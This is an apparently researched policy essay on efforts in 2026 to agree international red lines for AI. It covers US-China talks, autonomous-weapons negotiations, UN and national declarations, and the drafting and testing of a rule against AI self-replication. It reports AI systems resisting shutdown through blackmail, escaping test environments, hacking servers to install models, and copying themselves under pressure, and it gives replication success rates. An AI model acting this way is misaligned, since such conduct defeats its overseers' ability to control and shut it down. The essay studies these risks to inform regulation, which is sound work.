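The two countries had tried talking about AI before Lima, at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

The subject came up again when President Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software, and had shared it only with selected organisations, none of them Chinese. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American firms would develop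 powerful hacking tools and leave Chinese networks exposed.

After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI but did not go as far as Bessent. Neither described any limit on what the two governments themselves may do.

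American specialists disagreed about what the dialogue should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism in which the governments would define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas premature and proposed a regular exchange of testing methods, leaving red lines until there was more trust. Their approach is more likely to survive a bad year in relations, but a government could take part for a decade without conceding anything.

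Trump and Xi met again in September. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States then announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face breach, if agents from one country broke into systems in the other and the victim had to work out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. It would help the two governments handle an accident, but it would not prohibit either of them from doing anything.

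The broadest claim came from their November meeting in Shenzhen, and it has the weakest documentary support. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but that is a general principle that could apply equally to civilian products such as chatbots. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. None of the year's three meetings appears to have produced a signed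 text on AI.

Bessent's words leave the scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the second might cover only larger actions, such as a missile barrage. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", since a person who only receives a report is involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

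### Autonomous weapons at the UN

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The ICRC says they are already in use. The definition covers warship guns, which have been able to shoot down incoming missiles automatically for decades, as well as a drone that searches a town for people who look like soldiers.

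Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, and supporters of an autonomous weapons ban hoped to do the same. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let the experts start drafting before the parties had agreed whether the result would be binding.

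Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
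| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Five states, including Russia and the United States |

The full Assembly votes again on each resolution. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 in 2026. Its publisher, Stop Killer Robots, is the main coalition campaigning for a ban.

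These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. The resolutions mostly expressed concern and called for more talks. The 2024 one, for example, set up discussions in New York open to all states. A government could vote for that and still oppose binding rules, as the United States did before it turned against the resolution in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China, India, Israel and Türkiye among the countries that abstained in the full Assembly in 2024, along with Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states. Ukraine was fighting Russia and the other four feared they might have to, so these five may have been reluctant to give up a weapon that Russia would keep.

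### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most treaty proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Guterres and the ICRC want to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons designed to target people. An ICRC expert said the second type reduces human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). For the others, the ICRC has proposed restricting the kinds of target, where and how long the weapon operates, and its use where civilians are present. It also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

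Under this scheme, a navy could keep its automatic missile defences, because they fire at objects, for short periods, with a crew on hand. An army could send a drone to hunt enemy radars in a stretch of desert for an hour, but not over a city for a week. It could never use a drone that picked human targets by their body heat or faces. The scheme would also ban a drone that kept learning after launch, so that its operator no longer knew what it would attack.

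Some governments accept both parts but want the first to prohibit much less. They would ban only weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Using such weapons is already illegal, so this version would restate the law without adding a red line. The drone that hunts soldiers would remain legal if it could tell them from civilians, whereas the ICRC's version would ban it however accurate it became.

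### The 2026 deadline

In October 2023, Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They argued that "clear international red lines" would benefit every state (NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*). By March 2026, the Dutch chair of the Geneva group was saying that the deadline would realistically be missed (Al-Monitor, 2026). In August, the two leaders repeated their call, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

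On 5 September the experts agreed on a text. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a treaty, but the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The decision on whether to negotiate passed to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the conference lost its first day to a Russian objection over observers' rights.

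A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was then weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts supports the account. On Friday afternoon the text called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Overnight this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft promised to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

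The conference adopted that weaker text on 21 November. The group of experts now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The new mandate does go further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But Russia or the United States can still refuse to make the instrument binding in 2028, so they have lost nothing by the delay. Guterres renewed his call for a treaty three days later, five weeks before his deadline.

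Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 landmine ban. They could also ask the General Assembly to start talks by majority vote, which is how the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons began. Either route could produce a red line for the states that joined, but the major military powers would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with landmines. Several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that a ban is hard to sustain when the likely enemy hasn't joined it.

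### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and the ICRC say a treaty should protect "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, but states have never agreed on a definition. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a person who only presses a button. If software proposes 100 targets an hour and an officer approves every one, the officer has 36 seconds for each, which leaves no time to look for a school next door. The software is then effectively choosing the targets, even though a human approves them.

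In the opposite case, a captain launches a radar-hunting missile into an area of sea after checking that only enemy ships are there. The missile picks its own target, and nobody approves the final strike. Many people would say the captain has more control than the officer with the list. Control therefore seems to depend on what the operator knows, how predictable the weapon is, and how tightly the operator has limited where and when it can act. A rule requiring human approval of each shot would not address most of these factors.

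The United States has long preferred the term "judgment" to "control", and Pentagon policy since 2012 has required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement once, when deciding to launch, whereas "control" suggests being able to direct or stop the weapon later. "Appropriate" also lets the commander's own government decide how much judgement is enough. Al-Monitor reported that the Geneva draft under discussion in March combined the rival terms as "context appropriate human judgment and control". That wording kept both sides negotiating but did not settle whether someone must be able to recall a weapon after launch.

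The governments that resist have military as well as legal arguments. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which happens constantly in Ukraine, and a drone that can finish its attack alone will get through more often. The United States has also argued that autonomous functions can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Russia contends that existing law already covers the technology. According to JURIST, most governments at the November conference answered that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The majority seems right that existing law is hard to apply here, because it depends on what a commander intended and could foresee, and a machine's choice of target may reveal neither. The accuracy argument is stronger, but it is an argument against a ban on targeting people, not against limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate.

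### Why the nuclear limit was easier to state

Leaders give up little by promising that they, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and a country with submarines that can survive a first strike gains little from automating retaliation. Autonomous drones, by contrast, offer an advantage in wars that armies are fighting now. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare, the Pentagon's reaction showed how unwelcome limits can be, even when they come from a supplier.

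The nuclear limit also concerns a single decision that only a handful of people could ever make. "Autonomous weapons" covers thousands of devices, from sea mines to swarms of drones, with varying degrees of autonomy. Negotiators in Geneva had to define what they wanted to limit and then persuade 128 governments, while Biden and Xi only had to agree with each other on one sentence. If the two leaders had tried to specify how far AI may shape the warnings and options presented to a president, they would have faced the same problems of definition. The votes against Mexico's resolution suggest that they would also have met the same resistance.

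Neither limit includes a way to verify compliance. The nuclear pledges provide for no inspections or data exchange, and a government could hardly prove that a human controls its missiles without showing rivals how its command system works, and perhaps how to disable it. An inspector who saw a drone under a pilot's control could not know whether a software update would make it autonomous hours later. The November mandate does not mention verification, at least in the wording that delegates disputed. A separate treaty, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to review whether new weapons are lawful, but each government reviews its own, and few publish the results. The US and Chinese incident channel would let one government ask the other what had happened, but would give it no way to check the answer.

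## How close are governments to an international agreement on red lines?

On 22 September 2025, at a UN meeting in New York, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, no agreement meets its terms. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a weaker framework for managing risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

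### What the Global Call asked for

Three organisations ran the campaign: the French safety centre CeSIA, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed.

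The signatories include two former presidents, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Some signatories, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that red lines would bind. But the company staff signed as individuals, and most of the politicians are out of office or sit in parliaments, so very few signatories could commit a company or a government to anything.

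The campaign offers ten examples of red lines without endorsing any of them. Six concern how AI is used, and include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on systems that pose as humans without disclosing that they are AI, and on manipulating whole populations through superhuman persuasion. The other four concern what AI systems can do. One of these, which the campaign calls the termination principle, would forbid developing a system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost meaningful control of it.

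Some of the examples would be hard to apply. The hacking example covers AI that finds and exploits software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Whether a model crosses that line depends partly on how quickly software companies repair their products, so the same model could cross it one year but not the next.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee the rules. It calls for the agreement to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by its deadline. That was never likely in fifteen months, and the organisers' own timetable was more modest. Governments would endorse a few initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026, and the Global Dialogue in Geneva would define more in July. By December, either the UN General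 Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would open treaty talks.

Governments have missed these easier targets too. The New Delhi declaration stressed voluntary measures by industry, and the Geneva meeting did not produce a list. On 7 September, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted that the kind of agreement the campaign wanted did not exist. The declarations and plans that leaders have issued since then do not amount to one.

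### The treaty and the UNESCO recommendation

The Council of Europe's convention is the international AI text with the most legal force, but it does not ban anything itself. Under Article 16, each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that scanned faces at protests could review the practice, decide it was compatible with human rights, and continue without breaching the article. Each party sets up domestic oversight and reports to the others, but no international inspector checks the reports.

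The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. Ten signed on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, including the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States under President Biden. Canada, Japan and Switzerland had also signed by mid-2025, but no signatory had ratified it by then. China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only by invitation after the convention takes effect, and every existing party would have to agree.

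UNESCO's 2021 recommendation has less legal force, but its prohibition is much plainer: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." It has no exception for police or national security, so on paper it is stricter than anything in the EU's AI Act on the same subjects. But the recommendation defines neither term, so a government with cameras on every street can say they are for public safety, not mass surveillance.

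China endorsed the recommendation. The United States did not, because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. The Global Call cites the recommendation as proof that red lines already have worldwide support. The wording does have that support, but governments gave up very little by endorsing it because none of them has to apply it.

### The Geneva Dialogue

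GDN Online reported that the UN did not intend the July 2026 meeting in Geneva to produce a treaty. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE, and Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never before taken part in a discussion on AI.

Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, but he used the term for human rights. He argued in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that AI must never entrench discrimination, and that in courts, hospitals and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide". He discussed frontier models separately, under safety, and asked for common baselines and ways to test for risks. His most specific limits were in a proposed child safety pledge for companies, which would require testing before children could use a system and forbid companies from letting their AI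 generate sexual images of children.

The two chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement, according to UN ODET: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for international cooperation. The list contains no red lines and does not mention frontier models.

Before the meeting, Global Partners Digital (2026) had asked the chairs to include red lines in the official outcomes. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a list that civil-society groups then proposed for the chairs' summary. The list would have prohibited biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

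The written consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 submissions, help explain the result. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Since governments decide what the UN does, the summary reflects their priorities. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next Dialogue, in May 2027.

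### Two appeals in September

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, came closer to asking for limits on what AI can do. In *HRC 63*, his opening speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". He wanted independent verification and "agreed red lines", at least among the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains.

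That would be a much smaller group than the UN's 193 members. It would include the United States and China, along with places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply chips or the machines that make them. A deal among so few would be easier to negotiate, and the suppliers would have something to bargain with. But it would fail if either the United States or China refused, and the Human Rights Council has no power to bind them.

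Two weeks later, national leaders published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On 21 September, it had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, although the appeal remained open to others.

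The leaders want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Theirs is the only multinational text of the year that ties international action to a capability threshold. Under their proposal, if testers found that a new model could run its own research programme, governments would meet to discuss it, but the developer would not have to stop in the meantime.

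### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies, but Google, Meta and xAI were not. The United States and China did not sign. The list has since grown, and on 23 November President Emmanuel Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

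The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. This commitment resembles the Global Call's termination principle and is the most useful promise in the declaration. But the text does not specify when a developer has to use the mechanism. The commitment also doesn't cover models that others have downloaded or copies that have escaped, because the developer no longer controls them.

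The promises on outside checks are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company satisfied with its current arrangements could keep them unchanged. On incidents, governments and companies agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, a clause that could matter more later. Companies have to obey binding standards anyway, but the promise also seems to cover voluntary ones. For example, if Britain's AI Security Institute published a standard that forbade releasing a certain kind of model, and the government recognised it, OpenAI and Anthropic would already have promised to comply.

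### Two plans for 2027

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise apply it. The summit also produced a call to action focused on capacity-building.

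According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council the next day that companies that build AI must also be held accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are. But his list covers risk management and contains no prohibitions. States could add red lines during the negotiations, but Guterres leaves office at the end of December and will not be there to press for them.

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

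Britain has a plan for the G20, the group of major economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans will always keep control of AI. He had been speaking to the heads of AI companies and to the AI Security Institute, and warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for what he calls a Manchester Compact:

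- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham uses the language of a red line, but the guardrails are goals, and none of them would prohibit a company from starting recursive self-improvement, the danger he described. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these might include rules an inspector could apply.

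The G20's main advantage is that its members include the United States, China, India and Russia. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so Britain will have to choose between a vague text that everyone signs and a strict one that leaves out the countries whose support matters most.

### The texts compared

| Text | Prohibition | Threshold | Verification | Deadline | United States and China |
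|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | None; each party assesses whether to ban a use | None | Domestic oversight and reports to other parties | None | US signed in 2024; China is outside |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Social scoring and mass surveillance | None | Members report on themselves | None | China endorsed it; US was not a member |
| Geneva chairs' summary (July 2026) | None | None | None | None | States did not sign it |
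| Türk's appeal (7 September 2026) | Asks for red lines but drafts none | Two examples of AI that is "too powerful" | Asks for independent verification | None | A speech that binds neither |
| Call for Control (names at 21 September 2026) | None | Crossing one would lead states to meet | Independent evaluation; perhaps an international institution | None | Neither |
| Paris declaration (names at 9 November 2026) | None | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None | Neither |
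| Guterres's request (23 November 2026) | None | None | Independent evaluation and oversight | One year | A request that binds neither |
| Manchester Compact plan (30 November 2026) | A principle of human control, not yet a drafted ban | None | Checks by independent experts | During 2027 | Both belong to the G20; no agreed text |

The only outright prohibition is in a text that nobody can enforce. The recent texts contain more on testing and incident reports, probably because governments and companies can agree to look for dangers without first agreeing on what to do when they find one.

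### Why agreement is difficult

Observers disagree about whether the United States and China are moving closer together on AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* concludes that they are moving apart, while ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) presents a study that found they are converging on safety. Both could be right, because the two governments share some fears but differ on who should write the rules. The shared fears have led them to begin talking about incidents and guardrails. However, Washington rejects new global bodies, and in 2025 Beijing proposed one with its headquarters in Shanghai.

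Supporters of red lines sometimes exaggerate how much governments agree. The Global Call's website lists the US vice president, JD Vance, among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. That is difficult to reconcile with his speech at the Paris summit in February 2025, where he said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as ThePrint reported. Whether a country signs a declaration also depends a good deal on who is in office and who is hosting. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at that summit, although China supported it, according to DW (2025). Britain later signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, which China did not sign.

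American companies also disagree with each other. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Even a president who wanted a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. The Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it.

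Concerns about sovereignty could make the United States and China resist a treaty with serious verification, which would let foreigners examine their most valuable laboratories. Both have secrets to protect there, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. For small countries, sovereignty is a reason to want limits. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She agreed, and added that the power should be "a condition of the sale". Barbados could put that condition in its contracts without a treaty, but a large developer might decline to sell to a market of fewer than 300,000 people.

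People who support red lines often have different dangers in mind. Guterres used the term in Geneva for discrimination and automated decisions, Türk for systems that escape or resist being turned off, and the civil-society groups mainly for surveillance and manipulation. A government could sincerely support red lines and still object to most of those proposed. For instance, one that wants protection from foreign AI agents may not want to give up its own face recognition.

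The campaign's organisers are more optimistic. They held six workshops in five countries, and the same six subjects came up each time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging, but most attendees had chosen to spend a day discussing red lines. The UN consultations gathered a broader range of opinion, and governments preferred to start with capacity-building.

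### Treaty, moratorium, framework or crisis

The campaign argues that delaying a treaty would leave less room to act. It cites forecasts that AI systems would be able to replicate and spread on the internet between late 2025 and 2027. It also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear non-proliferation and a ban on biological weapons during the Cold War, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

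These precedents show that rivals can agree, but they are less encouraging about speed. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, largely because of its inspections. The biological weapons ban took much less time to negotiate but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. An AI treaty that governments finished in a year or two would probably resemble the biological weapons ban, with no inspections to detect violations.

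Willing countries could go ahead without the United States and China. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris declaration before they can sell in a market. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada all required companies to accept a list of red lines before selling there, American developers would have a strong reason to comply. But a rule on sales would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

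Others want a moratorium, in which developers would stop building more powerful systems until it was shown to be safe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause for six months, and none of the leading ones did. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A moratorium is simpler than a list of red lines, because governments could cap the compute in a training run without agreeing on which abilities are dangerous. It would also give them time to work that out. But the United States and China would have to give up the most, and they have so far agreed to less than other countries. Anyone who continued in secret would also gain an advantage.

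The UN has tried something similar with human cloning. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration against it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Global Call describes this as a crucial global norm. But Britain and China, which allowed cloning of embryos for medical research, voted against the declaration and continued to allow it.

Guterres and the leaders behind the Call for Control prefer a framework that governments can expand later. The best precedent is the effort to protect the ozone layer. In 1985 governments adopted a convention that committed them mainly to research and cooperation and did not limit any chemical. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits. Climate negotiators took the same approach from 1992, but global emissions kept rising for decades. One reason the ozone agreements worked better is that only a few companies made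 most of the chemicals that damage ozone, and they could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but a developer that gave up its most capable model would have no equivalent to sell.

A framework still looks like the most likely outcome for 2027. Britain and the UN both have plans for one, and leading companies have already accepted much of what it would contain. It would also create the tests and incident reports that any later red line would need. The danger is that governments will stop there and companies will cite the framework as evidence that nobody needs to go further.

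A gloomier view is that governments will accept real limits only after a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance.

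The events of 2026 fit this view fairly well. The leaders who signed the Call for Control referred to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", so the summer's incidents clearly helped to bring them together. But those incidents did little lasting damage, and they led to appeals and declarations rather than bans. A ban might require a much worse incident.

A crisis could plausibly push governments to agree on red lines, but waiting for one would be reckless. People might not be able to recover from a serious loss of control over AI and write better rules afterwards. A crisis could also make agreement harder. If AI agents from an American company shut down part of China's power grid, the Chinese government might treat it as an attack, and both governments might respond by building more powerful systems.

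Chernobyl also shows why governments should not wait for a crisis before they start drafting. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on emergency assistance and accident reporting in 1984 and 1985, so diplomats had texts to work from when the reactor exploded. But the 1986 conventions covered only warning and helping other countries. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

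## Can a red line be checked and enforced?

Most proposed red lines for AI systems are one sentence long, and an inspector could not apply them as written. "AI must not copy itself without permission" is one of the clearest, but to make it usable, a drafter still has to define copying, choose a test, decide what result counts as a breach, appoint a tester with enough access, and specify the response to a breach.

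### Drafting a rule against copying

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) defines self-replication literally, as an AI system creating, without human help, a running, separate copy of itself that works as the original does. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the system has to copy the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the application code and the software environment it runs in.

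A model could do much the same damage without meeting either definition. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into deliberately vulnerable test servers and set up a working AI model there. Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private, so the researchers had them install Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. This leaves an unsupervised AI running on someone else's computer, even though it is not self-replication. In some runs the agent downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face rather than copying the files it already had, and a developer could argue that a download is not a copy. The rule should therefore cover any capable model that an agent installs, by any route.

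"Permission" also needs a careful definition. A company may want an agent to start extra copies of a model when demand is heavy, which is one of the test scenarios in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. If the company's only instruction was to keep the service running, the agent could treat almost any copying as authorised. A better rule would require a named person to approve the machines and the number of copies beforehand.

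The choice of test depends on whether the drafter is worried about what a model can do or tends to do. To measure ability, a tester tells the model to copy itself and sees whether it succeeds. *RepliBench*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is a set of such tests. To measure tendency, a tester gives the model an ordinary job in conditions where copying would help, such as a network where an automated process keeps shutting services down, and watches what it does. In January 2026, the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* summarised the institute's finding that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half the models tried to copy themselves when their work put them under pressure. A ban on unauthorised copying concerns behaviour, so it needs the test of tendency,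 but a test of ability can show how tightly a developer should guard the model.

One unauthorised copy can count as a breach of a red line on behaviour, but the drafter of a red line on ability has to choose a success rate. The choice matters because abilities can change quickly. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36, so its success rate is 33 per cent if refusals are excluded and 15 per cent if they count as failures. Excluding them is safer, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model accepts it.

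The finished rule might read:

> No AI system may install itself, or another AI model able to act on its own, on any computer unless a named officer has given written approval for the machine and the number of copies. Before a developer uses a new model extensively or releases it, an independent evaluator must test whether the model breaks this rule unprompted. The developer must give the evaluator a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning and the computer logs. If the model can install a working copy in more than 10 per cent of attempts when told to, the developer must keep it under the strictest security. After one unauthorised copy, the developer must disconnect the model, disable every copy and tell the regulator within 24 hours. The developer may resume only when the evaluator confirms that the fault has been fixed.

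Any threshold, including 10 per cent, would be partly arbitrary, but it should be low because each copy can make more. None of the laws on frontier models in the EU, California, New York or China contains such a rule, and companies have relaxed their own rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

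### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Suppose the evaluator runs 100 trials and the model never makes an unauthorised copy. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance of 100 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that the evaluator cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit on the breach rate after *n* trials without a breach is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 clean trials, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3 per cent, and a 3 per cent rate would mean 30,000 breaches over a million uses.

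| Clean trials | Highest breach rate still plausible | Breaches that rate would produce in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | 300 |
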